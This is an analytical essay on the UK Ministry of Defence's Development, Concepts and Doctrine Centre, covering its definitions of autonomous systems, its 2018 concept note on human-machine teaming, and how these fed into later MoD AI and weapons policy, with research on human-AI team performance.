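# The UK Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre on AI and human-machine teaming

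## The Centre and its definition of an autonomous system, to 2018

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC, or the Centre) was the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank. It was based at Shrivenham, near Swindon, alongside the Defence Academy, and drew its staff from the three armed services, the Civil Service and partner nations. It published forecasts of long-term global trends, papers on how British forces might fight in future, and guidance on how they should fight now. Its lawyers also reviewed whether new weapons were lawful. Its best-known text on artificial intelligence, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), argued that military advantage will go to the side that best combines people with machines. When the paper came out in May 2018, the Centre had been using much the same definition of an "autonomous system" for seven years, and a House of Lords committee had just asked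 the Ministry to change it.

The Centre grew out of the government's 1998 Strategic Defence Review and was first called the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre. It took the DCDC name in April 2006, when, according to a Ministry statement quoted in Powerbase's *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre*, it expanded to become the defence authority for doctrine, concepts and futures work. On 1 July 2024 it became Defence Futures as part of a change at Strategic Command, then its parent organisation. Defence Futures has since closed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page says it was restructured as Defence Futures and Force Design as a result of a wider programme called Defence Reform, but gives no date. The successor belongs to the Military Strategic Headquarters and, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* page, still writes concepts,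 now looking about 15 years ahead.

### Concepts and doctrine

The Centre, at Shrivenham, publishes both concepts and doctrine, and doctrine has more authority because it is the official account of how the forces operate today. In a procurement document, the UK Ministry of Defence described concepts as outlines of how the forces may operate in the future, and doctrine as guidelines for commanders based on best practice and experience. The Centre's 2018 paper, a joint concept note (JCN), was meant to guide planning and was not binding. It was written for commanders and for people who make policy, do research, plan forces and buy equipment. The Centre's 2017 drone doctrine had an overlapping readership of operational commanders, planning staff and everyone who bought, flew or supported the aircraft.

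The joint doctrine note (JDN) is a quicker and looser form of doctrine. Shields, in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for *Air Power Review*, explained that the Centre used such notes for fast-moving subjects and put them through less rigorous staffing than formally endorsed doctrine. Some notes captured good practice early, while others set out a position for debate.

In the 2018 concept note, a human-machine team combines people, AI software and robotic systems so that each does what it does best. The note's term "remote and automated systems" (RAS) is a collective name for uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels, which the Centre extended to AI software used in command and cyber operations. Command and control (C2), also used in the note, means the people, processes, structures and technology through which commanders direct forces.

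### "Automated" and "autonomous"

The Centre's definition of an autonomous system comes from its writing on drones. In March 2011 it issued JDN 2/11, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, to start a debate on what uncrewed aircraft could do for the UK up to 2030. The preface disclaims any consensus on the contents, but the three services had agreed the terminology, and the Centre told staff to use it.

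Manufacturers and academics used "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft. The Centre thought it impossible to satisfy every community, so it chose two simple definitions to distinguish the terms.

| | Automated system | Autonomous system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How it acts | Responds to sensor inputs by following a predefined set of rules | Understands "higher level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings and acts to bring about a desired state |
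| Choice | Produces whatever outcome the rules provide | Decides on a course of action from a number of alternatives |
| People | Not mentioned | Does not depend on human oversight and control, though both may be present |
| Predictability | Anyone who knows the rules can predict the output | Overall activity is predictable; individual actions may not be |

The commentary beneath the definitions made the requirements for autonomy even stricter. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware", with a human level of situational understanding, and would respond at least as well as an aircraft with a crew. No such technology existed, so the Centre concluded that no uncrewed aircraft in service or in development counted as autonomous. It expected that systems running on very complex rules would appear and that people would call them autonomous. The Centre considered such a system only automated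 as long as someone could show that it followed its rules and lacked human-level understanding.

A system that has learned from data fits neither definition well. It may not follow rules that anyone wrote down, and its behaviour may be hard to predict, but it may still understand nothing about a commander's intent. By 2018 the Centre was writing about the difficulty of assuring "non-deterministic" systems that adapt as they operate, yet it kept both definitions.

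JDP 0-30.2, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), replaced the 2011 note and gave its two definitions the higher status of full joint doctrine. The Centre kept the definitions almost word for word but took out the note's speculative material, which it considered better suited to concept papers. It warned readers that other countries and equipment makers used the terms differently. It also explained that the choice of words mattered because the UK had tied them to its policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law.

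### A worked example

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries a library of radar signatures from enemy missile launchers. Before take-off, an officer marks out a search area, sets a time limit and selects the signatures to look for. The aircraft flies its search pattern and fires when a signal matches the library, without anyone approving the strike.

Under the UK wording, this aircraft is automated. It applies fixed rules to sensor inputs, and someone who knows the rules can predict how it will respond to a given signal. It does not understand why the officer wants the launchers destroyed, so it could not decide to spare one because the reason had lapsed. Since it completes the whole mission without human intervention, it fits the 2011 note's term "fully automated".

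Other definitions are based on what the weapon does to its targets. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a later parliamentary inquiry, the academic Tom Watts treats a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, track and strike prespecified target profiles within parameters that people have set. The same aircraft from the example meets every part of that test. The two definitions differ because the UK's depends on how much the machine understands, while Watts's depends on which decisions people have handed over to it.

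The example also shows a weakness in the idea of predictable output. The officer knows the rule but cannot know what will enter the search area, or whether a launcher will be parked beside a school. The Ministry of Defence conceded a similar point in 2017, observing that predictability tends to fall as the mission and its surroundings become more complex.

Phalanx, a gun system for destroying incoming fire, entered service in the 1980s and has an automatic mode for moments when a person could not react in time. The Centre classed it as automated, and stressed that it works in self-defence and within very limited parameters. Its automatic mode would count as autonomous under a definition based on selecting and attacking targets.

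### What the pledge excluded

In the 2017 publication, the Ministry said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It added that such weapons did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". Under the definition, the pledge did not rule out any weapon that engineers could have built at the time, and the launcher-hunting aircraft would not have breached it.

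Any restraint on such an aircraft had to come from a separate policy that UK weapons would always operate under human control. The doctrine is less clear about what that control required. For weapons with automatic modes, the Ministry's assurance was that a person always set the parameters, as the officer in the example did. Other passages suggest a stricter requirement. One describes a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, after which a human authorises any attack. Another calls for some supervision throughout long missions in complex settings, which would require a two-way data link, though possibly an intermittent one. The Centre also doubted that commanders or politicians would want to give up control of lethal force, and said the UK needed "increasing automation, not autonomy". These passages weigh against the example aircraft, but none states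 a minimum level of human control that it would fail to meet.

The campaign group Article 36 made this complaint within days of publication, in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. It welcomed the UK's admission that its definition differed from those of other states, and said it would have welcomed the pledge too had the definition not been "so far-fetched". The group worried that a definition that only systems far in the future could meet would leave developers free to build weapons in which software repeatedly chose the targets, since no designer would need to claim that the software "understood" anything. The doctrine supports this criticism of the pledge, but it does not show that the Ministry was planning such weapons.

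### The Lords committee and the government's reply

On 16 April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made the same objection in *AI in the UK* (2018), the report of a ten-month inquiry that also covered health care, jobs and education. On weapons, the committee warned that without agreed definitions the country could stumble "through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It found the UK's reference to higher-level intent "clearly out of step" with most other governments' definitions. In its view, this limited the UK's role in international debates, weakened its claim to moral leadership and obstructed work on a common definition. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* also highlighted a domestic danger, an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry".

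The committee recommended a definition the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world. It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree the new wording within eight months.

The UK Government replied in June with a single paragraph, saying the Ministry had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system". The UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons had not agreed on a definition, and the UK would keep working with it towards one. The reply did not mention the proposed panel. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, a minister again cited the lack of international consensus.

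The committee had written as though the rest of the world shared one definition, and the government was right that it did not. But states can disagree about the exact words and still agree on the kind of thing they are trying to define, and the committee's criticism was that the UK was defining something else. That criticism holds even without a finished text in Geneva. If anything, the UK had reason to move closer to the other participants while the text was still open.

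### Annex A of the 2018 note

The concept note on human-machine teaming appeared between the committee's report and the government's reply. Its two-page Annex A is less strict about terminology than the previous year's doctrine. In 2017 the Centre had complained of "misleading debate" about terms that had specific meanings in the UK. In the annex it wrote that there was no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, because people judge autonomy subjectively and in context, and it distinguished three uses of the word.

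In tactical and technical discussions, a system is autonomous when its capabilities exceed the demands of its task and surroundings, so that it does not need continuous human control. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with sophistication, so a landmine can qualify.

In ethical and legal debate, "autonomy" suggests agency and independent decision-making, a sense the Centre thought arguably applied only to sentient beings. The note covered only the era of narrow AI, meaning AI built for specific tasks, and the Centre said no machine would have this kind of autonomy in that era. It repeated the 2017 pledge but accepted that systems such as Phalanx were "very highly automated".

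It found the relative sense more useful. Here autonomy is a capability to accomplish a particular task, and a system can have more or less of it. People can raise or lower it for each function by changing the limits in the programming, as they weigh risk against efficiency. On this view the launcher-hunting aircraft has a great deal of autonomy in searching and firing but none in choosing its mission, so the whole machine does not need a single label.

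The Centre's best argument against a broad legal definition, given in the note's main text, is the example of a Nevada law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted AI for human decision-making. That wording also covered ordinary cars with crash avoidance or anti-lock brakes, which hindered vehicle sales, and the state soon repealed the law. A definition of autonomous weapons could likewise cover more than intended. The example is a good reason to draft carefully, but it does little to justify a definition so narrow that it covers no existing machine.

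In *Shifting definitions* (July 2018), the campaign group Article 36 called the annex a "subtle but significant" response to parliamentary pressure. It added that the Ministry had neither rejected nor replaced the old definition. The group placed that definition within the ethical and legal sense of autonomy, and saw the relative sense as a way to discuss how AI and people should share particular functions.

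The group is right that the Centre stopped insisting on a sharp line and preferred to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. Its account of where the old definition belongs is less convincing. The annex refers readers to the lexicon for the "endorsed definitions" and never assigns them to any of the three senses. Both definitions reappear in the lexicon, with "unmanned aircraft" widened to cover other vehicles and systems and the test of higher-level intent unchanged. The Centre did put the pledge under the ethical heading, but this weakens the pledge, because the same paragraph rules out any machine having autonomy in that sense for the foreseeable future.

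The Lords committee may have prompted the change, but this is unproven. Only weeks separate the two documents, although the committee had been at work since the previous summer and the Ministry knew of the criticism before then. The extent of the change is clearer, because the government said in its reply, after the annex, that the definition would stay. A concept note could not have altered doctrine in any case.

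Article 36 wanted the UK to specify the minimum human control that must remain when forces identify a target and choose to attack it, rather than quickly adopt a new definition. Annex A sets no such minimum and leaves the balance between AI and direct human control to be decided for each task.

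## The 2018 case for human-machine teams

In *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018), the Centre expected cheap machines to become more common in war and to fail in ways that people could learn to anticipate. It wanted forces to organise their people and machines to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Little in the paper depends on the disputed definition of an autonomous system.

The note's argument covers the years to 2035 but considers only narrow AI, so the Centre warned that its assumptions and deductions would no longer hold if artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything a human brain can do equally well, were close to being built. The Centre did not explain how to tell when that point had been reached.

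### Three phases and a naval precedent

The UK Ministry of Defence expected robotics and AI to improve exponentially, so slow early progress would give little sign of the large gains to come. It thought nobody could confidently predict the timing of this growth, and described three overlapping phases instead of giving dates.

In the "augment" phase, remotely operated machines and single-purpose software such as face recognition add a little to existing forces, which need only adjust how they fight. In "parallel", machines work beside older equipment in an equal role. They watch large areas for long periods and collect so much data that commanders need software to sort it. In "supersede", cheap machines make some older equipment obsolete. An uncrewed fighter might beat a crewed one by reacting faster than any pilot. Swarms might make tanks useless without hitting them, by destroying the tankers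 that carry their fuel.

The Centre modelled this sequence on the way aircraft overtook the battleship. Between the world wars, most naval investment went into battleships. Their displacement almost tripled, their main guns doubled in range and their speed rose by half, but they remained the same kind of weapon. Aircraft began as slow, lightly armed scouts that helped the ships aim their guns. Competition among manufacturers, much of it for civilian customers, improved them quickly, and by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated war at sea. The Centre concluded that modest spending on a young technology can bring much larger improvements than heavy spending on a mature one.

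This is a single case, chosen with hindsight, and the Centre did not discuss new technologies that never overtook old ones. Its evidence on cost is more direct. In 2017 a US general said that an American ally had fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter.

The Centre expected AI to change cyber operations first, because few physical limits apply there. The most dangerous attackers already spent long periods searching for weaknesses in a target's defences, which took skill and labour. Once AI could do this, anyone who bought or stole the software could attack without much expertise, and copying it would cost almost nothing. The Centre thought this "likely to be a live issue by 2020 or soon thereafter". That forecast is hard to disprove because "soon thereafter" has no end date and the Centre did not say how capable the software had to be. The Centre also left out the cost of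 the computing needed to run the software.

### Where machines fail

The note's third chapter follows the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat associated with the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A commander observes the situation, orients by working out what the observations mean, decides, acts, and then observes the result. The side that completes the loop faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. The Centre expected AI to speed up the whole loop but also to introduce new weaknesses.

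The Centre expected machines to dominate observation, but an enemy can manipulate what they see. In the Centre's example, a system identifies a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Adversarial software then changes the pixels' colours too slightly for a person to notice, and the system identifies the new picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Experimenters had also used stickers to make self-driving cars misread road signs. The Centre therefore rejected the idea that forces would see everything on future battlefields, and expected decoys and concealment to matter more.

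Orientation raises the problem of late handover. An automated system tends to work well up to the limits of its design and then fail suddenly, whereas a person's performance usually declines gradually. Some systems detect that they are near a limit and alert an operator, but the alert comes at the most stressful moment, when the operator has not been paying attention and has no time to find out what is wrong. People are also poor at monitoring screens and lose skills they no longer practise. The Centre cited the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as a textbook case of faded skills and failure to understand the situation. It proposed giving operators active work, such as searching for a known object or exploring for anomalies, and building systems that detect when an operator is overloaded and take over some tasks.

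Speed would push tactical decisions towards machines, especially when both sides had fast AI or when an area held only combatants. The Centre still wanted people to watch for unintended interactions, citing the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems entered a loop and temporarily wiped trillions of dollars off US shares in under 36 minutes. But checking every step gives up the speed that justified using the machine, while a supervisor who checks only occasionally may become inattentive, as in the handover problem. The note's proposal for variable autonomy, discussed below, is an attempt to manage this conflict but does not remove it.

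In the action stage, the Centre expected small, dispersed machines to share information locally and to need only brief orders. It gave the example of telling a drone to watch an area, report enemy units and otherwise stay silent except for a status update every three days. Whoever set up such a network first could learn an area's normal patterns and then spot an opponent who started to move.

### Dividing the work

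The Centre judged how hard a task would be to automate by how easily someone could codify it, with clear rules, measures of success and features to recognise. The mental effort a job demands of people is a poor guide. By the Centre's test, accounting, insurance estimates and medical diagnosis were proving open to automation, while waiting at tables was not.

People still did better than machines where information was ambiguous or a situation was new, because they can improvise from skills they already have. The Centre's example is a soldier assaulting a city building, who may have to judge whether someone is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. The soldier also has to open doors, climb ropes and shift debris, all of which were very difficult for robots. The Centre expected such work to be among the last that forces would automate. It acknowledged that the boundary between what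 people and machines did better was moving, and that machines already outperformed people at some kinds of image recognition.

The Centre warned against designing systems on the principle of "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder". It thought such systems would be cheap but less resilient and less effective. The handover problem helps to explain why, since much of the remainder consists of emergencies, and the people who have to deal with them are out of practice because they no longer do the routine work.

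### How many drones can one person control?

Because machines would greatly outnumber people, the Centre treated human attention as the scarce resource. Working memory holds about seven items, but only two or three when the items keep changing. Army doctrine advised commanders to direct no more than five subordinate groups. In 2016 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the defence company Qinetiq ran trials in which operators coped with up to four or five systems at once, provided no system needed concentrated attention. Operators flying a drone by hand through difficult terrain gave it all their attention and ignored the other systems, intentionally or not.

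Swarms offer a way around the limit. The Centre cited a 2004 study of large drone teams as evidence that operators could effectively control 80 or more drones when the swarm appeared to them as a single entity.

A unit with 20 drones needs four or five operators if each operator controls five or four drones individually, but only one if the drones act as a single swarm.

Now one drone must descend between buildings, and someone has to fly it by hand. In the four-person team, that operator's other four drones pass to three colleagues who are already at their limit, leaving them with 19 drones between them and at least one person with seven. The five-person team can cope because four people share the remaining 19, and none needs to take more than five. The lone swarm operator has nobody to hand over to, so either a second person takes the difficult drone or the other 19 carry on unsupervised.

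The five-person team has more people than routine work seems to need. The spare capacity helps when something goes wrong, but only if operators can quickly hand drones to one another. The Centre therefore wanted a shared pool of machines with common controls, rather than assigning each machine to one person.

The Centre described operators watching video feeds and steering aircraft, but gave no figure for how many proposed attacks one person could properly judge. This is an important limit when applying the evidence to armed drones, because a swarm that an operator steers as a single object may still find 20 different targets, each with its own surroundings.

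### Variable autonomy, trust and the law

The note's main text uses the term "variable autonomy" for the adjustable autonomy of Annex A. The Centre presented it as a form of mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose how to achieve it. A commander allows more freedom when speed matters and less when a mistake would be serious. Operators would leave low-risk, routine tasks to machines and concentrate on whatever was important or ambiguous. Pre-set permissions would limit what each person could do. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room might be allowed to point a drone's camera at a target briefly, but not to fly the aircraft.

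The comparison with subordinates is loose because mission command relies on the subordinate understanding what the commander wants, and under the Centre's own definitions no existing machine understood intent. The scheme also relies on alerts reaching people early enough for them to understand the problem and act. A system that mistakes a panda for a gibbon with 99.3% confidence would have no sign of a problem to trigger an alert.

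How much freedom operators allow will depend on trust, which the Centre traced to four sources:

- **Mechanical understanding:** people are more comfortable with a system when they know how it works.
- **Predictability:** they have more confidence in it when they can anticipate what it will do.
- **Familiarity:** they come to trust it by seeing it work well often.
- **Context:** they adjust their trust to the conditions, as drivers do on icy roads.

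When one person controls many machines, a fall in reliability quickly reduces trust in the whole system and adds to the operator's workload, so an unreliable swarm needs more people. The listed sources explain why people trust machines, but they don't show that the trust is justified. AI that is opaque or adapts as it operates is weak on the first two sources, so operators rely more on familiarity. But a long run of easy successes is weak evidence of how a machine will perform in an unfamiliar emergency. The Centre wanted testing, standards and certification to provide firmer grounds for trust.

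The Centre said more firmly that assessing risk in context "will remain a human responsibility". It also recognised that AI could make this responsibility nominal by filtering information so that only one choice looks rational, leaving the operator to approve it under the "illusion of a human made decision". Suppose software shows an officer a possible missile launcher, a high confidence score and a countdown, but leaves out a second sensor's conflicting report. The officer can still refuse, but has been shown no reason to. The Centre called for "meaningful human accountability" without saying how much information, time or choice an operator must have.

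The Centre's most contentious legal claim is that if some highly automated weapons came to comply better than other weapons with the rules of distinction and proportionality, states might find it hard to justify not using them. Distinction requires telling combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. The claim is plausible for well-defined targets, because a machine does not tire or lose concentration. But the Centre offered no evidence for it, and both rules can require the kind of contextual judgement that the Centre had assigned to people.

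### The chess example

The Centre's main evidence that human-machine teams outperform machines alone comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers enter in any combination, and two American amateurs using three computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their better process for directing their computers. The Centre called the episode a "cautionary tale" against assuming that people have nothing to add once computers overtake them.

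The chess example was already dated by 2018, because a computer playing alone had won a major freestyle tournament the year before and the best human-computer team had come third. According to a footnote in the same chapter of the note, DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess to the highest level in four hours.

Even in their best years, the teams did not outperform computers on every measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone in the same period. Freestyle entries supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, but they fell slightly short of parity on average error per move. Programs could also enter freestyle events alone, so the comparison does not cleanly separate teams from computers.

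A simulation suggests why the advantage faded. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each team's score was its share of the available points over 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish. When the partners were closely matched, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35, while a team whose manager had learned when to rely on each partner scored 0.54. The benefit shrank as Leela was made stronger, and in the two most unequal pairings, neither of the practical managers tested produced a team that outscored Leela alone.

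A manager that could simulate how the game would continue still found gains in those unequal teams. The weaker partner helped only at a few important moments, which were hard to identify. No people took part, so the experiment shows how the problem of choosing between partners works but cannot measure how well soldiers would solve it.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Chess also shows the need for a clear standard of success. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, set out two comparisons, writing P for performance, H for the human and A for the AI:

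- Augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive when the team does better than the person alone, and synergy is positive when the team also does better than the AI alone. If a person scores 60, an AI 90 and the two together 80, augmentation is +20 and synergy is −10.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both comparisons to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. It pooled 370 results as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and reached much the same result with almost entirely different studies.

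| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the newer experiments never tested the AI alone.

The averages combine opposite results, which matters for the Centre's claim. In the 2024 data, combinations beat both partners when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

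This is evidence against one common kind of team, in which software recommends and a person decides. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked that way, as would much of the decision support that the Centre wanted in headquarters. It is weaker evidence on the division of labour that the note focuses on, because only three of the 2024 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. That supports the Centre's approach, though the researchers caution that the association does not establish causation.

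Training may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included any condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice. Where people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, synergy tended to be positive (0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). With explanations alone it was negative (−0.31). No experiment had varied the feedback deliberately, so the difference could have other causes. The finding fits the Centre's demand for realistic training in which people learn a system's limits. But late or noisy feedback obstructs learning, as Berger and colleagues note, and forces may never find out whether a decision to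 strike was correct.

None of these experiments reproduces combat. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure for weapons, because a person who slows the system down may still be worth including if they prevent a rare but disastrous mistake. Where law or policy requires a human decision, teams should be compared with people working alone, and the evidence favours teams. But the Centre's claim was about outperforming opponents. An opponent with no such requirement will compare the team with the machine alone. For tasks at which the machine has become clearly better than people, most of the evidence since 2018 suggests that having a person make the final choice would lower performance.

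## From concept to Ministry policy, 2018 to 2025

In 2022 the British Army published its *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, subtitled *Generating Human-Machine Teams*. It thanked the Centre (slightly misnamed as the "Defence Concepts and Doctrine Centre") for commenting on a draft, and cited the 2018 note in the glossary. Few later policies both cite the note and name the Centre as a contributor. Others share only ideas or phrases with the note, which is weak evidence that they drew on it, because the Centre had taken much of its material from published research that anyone in the Ministry could read.

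Even the Army's citation has little substance, because the glossary entry for "human-machine team" repeats a sentence about what the note covers instead of defining a team.

The Army wanted machines to give it more combat power, let it act faster and keep soldiers out of danger. It described three stages. In "enhanced" teams, soldiers use machines as tools within existing units. In "integrated" teams, the Army designs units in which people and machines each do part of a task. In "supervised" teams, machines outperform people, who only watch over them. These stages look like the Centre's sequence of augment, parallel and supersede, but the Army credited the first two to its own working definitions. The Army also set dates, which the Centre had avoided doing: a light brigade with added machines by 2025, integrated brigades by 2030 and machines throughout a division by 2035.

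Like the Centre, the Army wanted to vary a machine's autonomy with the task, and it wrote that trust must be "optimised rather than simply maximised". Its supervised stage is harder to reconcile with the Centre's 2018 note. The Army expected supervision to preserve "meaningful human control" over machines that do the job better than their supervisors. The Centre had warned that people monitor screens badly and lose skills they stop using, and the Army did not explain how these supervisors would recognise a machine's mistakes.

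The Centre had meanwhile turned to the human half of the team with *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with the German armed forces' planning office. It proposed treating the person as a "platform" that forces could improve, like a vehicle or an aircraft. While the 2018 note had mostly taken human limits as given and considered how to arrange machines around them, the 2021 paper examined how far science could move those limits, through means ranging from better sleep and nutrition to drugs, exoskeletons, brain interfaces and genetic modification. It separated optimisation, which brings people up to their biological potential, from enhancement, which takes them past it. The Centre saw augmentation as a way to integrate people and machines more closely. For instance, an interface that let an operator absorb information faster might allow one person to control more drones. Augmentation would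 also raise a problem of consent, since a soldier under orders may not feel free to refuse an implant.

### Teaming becomes the default

In June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence said in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that human-machine teaming would be "our default approach to AI adoption". It gave ethical and legal reasons, and also expected a "multiplier effect" from combining human inventiveness with fast machine analysis. It described machines as good at "doing things right" and people as good at "doing the right things". The Centre had already divided the work in much the same way, but so had many others, and the Ministry named no source for the passage.

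In the companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that teaming "delivers the best outcomes" in effectiveness, use of resources, ease of integration and ease of dealing with problems. A footnote to that sentence cites only the 2018 note.

This is the best evidence that the note reached policy. But the note is a concept paper whose main example of teams beating machines was a chess tournament, which is weak support for a policy. Vaccaro and colleagues later pooled experiments and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The Ministry's default is easier to defend on its other ground, that a person must be accountable for what the forces do.

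*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* also set out five ethical principles, which apply to all defence AI from office software to weapons:

- **Human-centricity:** assess the effects on everyone a system touches, including the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** establish who answers for the outcomes and how people exercise control.
- **Understanding:** ensure that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role.
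- **Bias and harm mitigation:** act in advance against unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability:** show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

The Ministry wrote its ethical principles for AI with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. Under "responsibility", it recognised that software can complicate accountability by sorting and filtering what decision-makers see. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre had raised a similar concern about the "illusion of a human made decision", though the Ministry did not credit the Centre.

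An ethics panel advised on the drafting. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, which had criticised the UK's old definition of an autonomous system. But the panel could not make decisions, and it took no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of Article 36's complaint. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) warned that principles, policy and governance are "not enough to ensure ethical outcomes" unless the whole organisation puts them into practice.

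### Context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry set a separate standard for weapons, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that find, choose and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting the limits within which it operates. The Ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may need to fire faster than any person could react.

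A fixed rule that a person must approve every strike would forbid both that defence and the launcher-hunting aircraft described earlier, wherever the aircraft flew. Under the 2022 standard, the officer who chooses the aircraft's search area, time limit and radar signatures is already involved, but that involvement must be enough for the circumstances. It might be enough for an hour over empty desert and far too little for two days over a city.

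The Ministry answers that question itself, case by case, and said it would do so as systematically as it reviews the legality of new weapons. Military lawyers on the Centre's staff carried out those legal reviews, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. The Centre was therefore directly involved in judging particular weapons, whatever its papers contributed to the wording of policy.

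The Ministry later explained "involvement" more fully in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). It includes every point at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit a system:

- Before use, they test the system and train its operators.
- During use, they follow targeting procedures, set parameters and monitor performance.
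- Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the system.

This breadth has a sound basis, since even an attentive operator may be unable to control a badly tested weapon. It also lets the Ministry count decisions as human control even if they were made long before anyone knew who or what would be in the target area.

The UK's pledge changed along with the standard. The Ministry repeated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but now in a passage on weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. It no longer mentioned a machine's ability to understand higher-level intent. On that reading, the pledge rules out something engineers could build, such as an armed drone sent out with no limits on where it flies or what it attacks. The Ministry moved towards Article 36's position but did not set the minimum level of human control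 that the group wanted.

### From principles to duties

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into instructions for its staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook in which "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice.

The document lists the 2018 note among its references but never cites it in the text. The section on human-AI teams instead cites, by number, a NATO survey of technology trends. This may be a mistake, because at least one other reference number in the document is wrong. The Ministry acknowledged the note but did not show which requirements came from it.

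Each project must begin with an assessment of its ethical risks, and the team must repeat the assessment if the project changes materially. The overall rating determines who has to approve the work.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | The Ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
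| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other organisation running the project |

Teams rate the risk that would remain if all their safeguards worked as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards could therefore keep a dangerous project from reaching senior officials.

Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's executive board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When one organisation hands a system to another, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

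The technical duties cover much of what the Centre had asked for under testing, standards and certification. Developers must define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, test it at the edges of those conditions and show that it behaves safely outside them. They must analyse how an enemy could mislead it, as in the Centre's example of the panda and the gibbon. If they retrain it, they must check that it has not lost old abilities. Commanders must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

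For human-machine teams, designers must analyse which functions go to people and which to AI in every mode of operation, and show that people remain accountable for the effects. A design team that automated whatever it could and left the rest to people would struggle to meet these requirements. The Ministry also called for training on unusual cases in which operators have to return to older ways of working, which is relevant to the late-handover problem.

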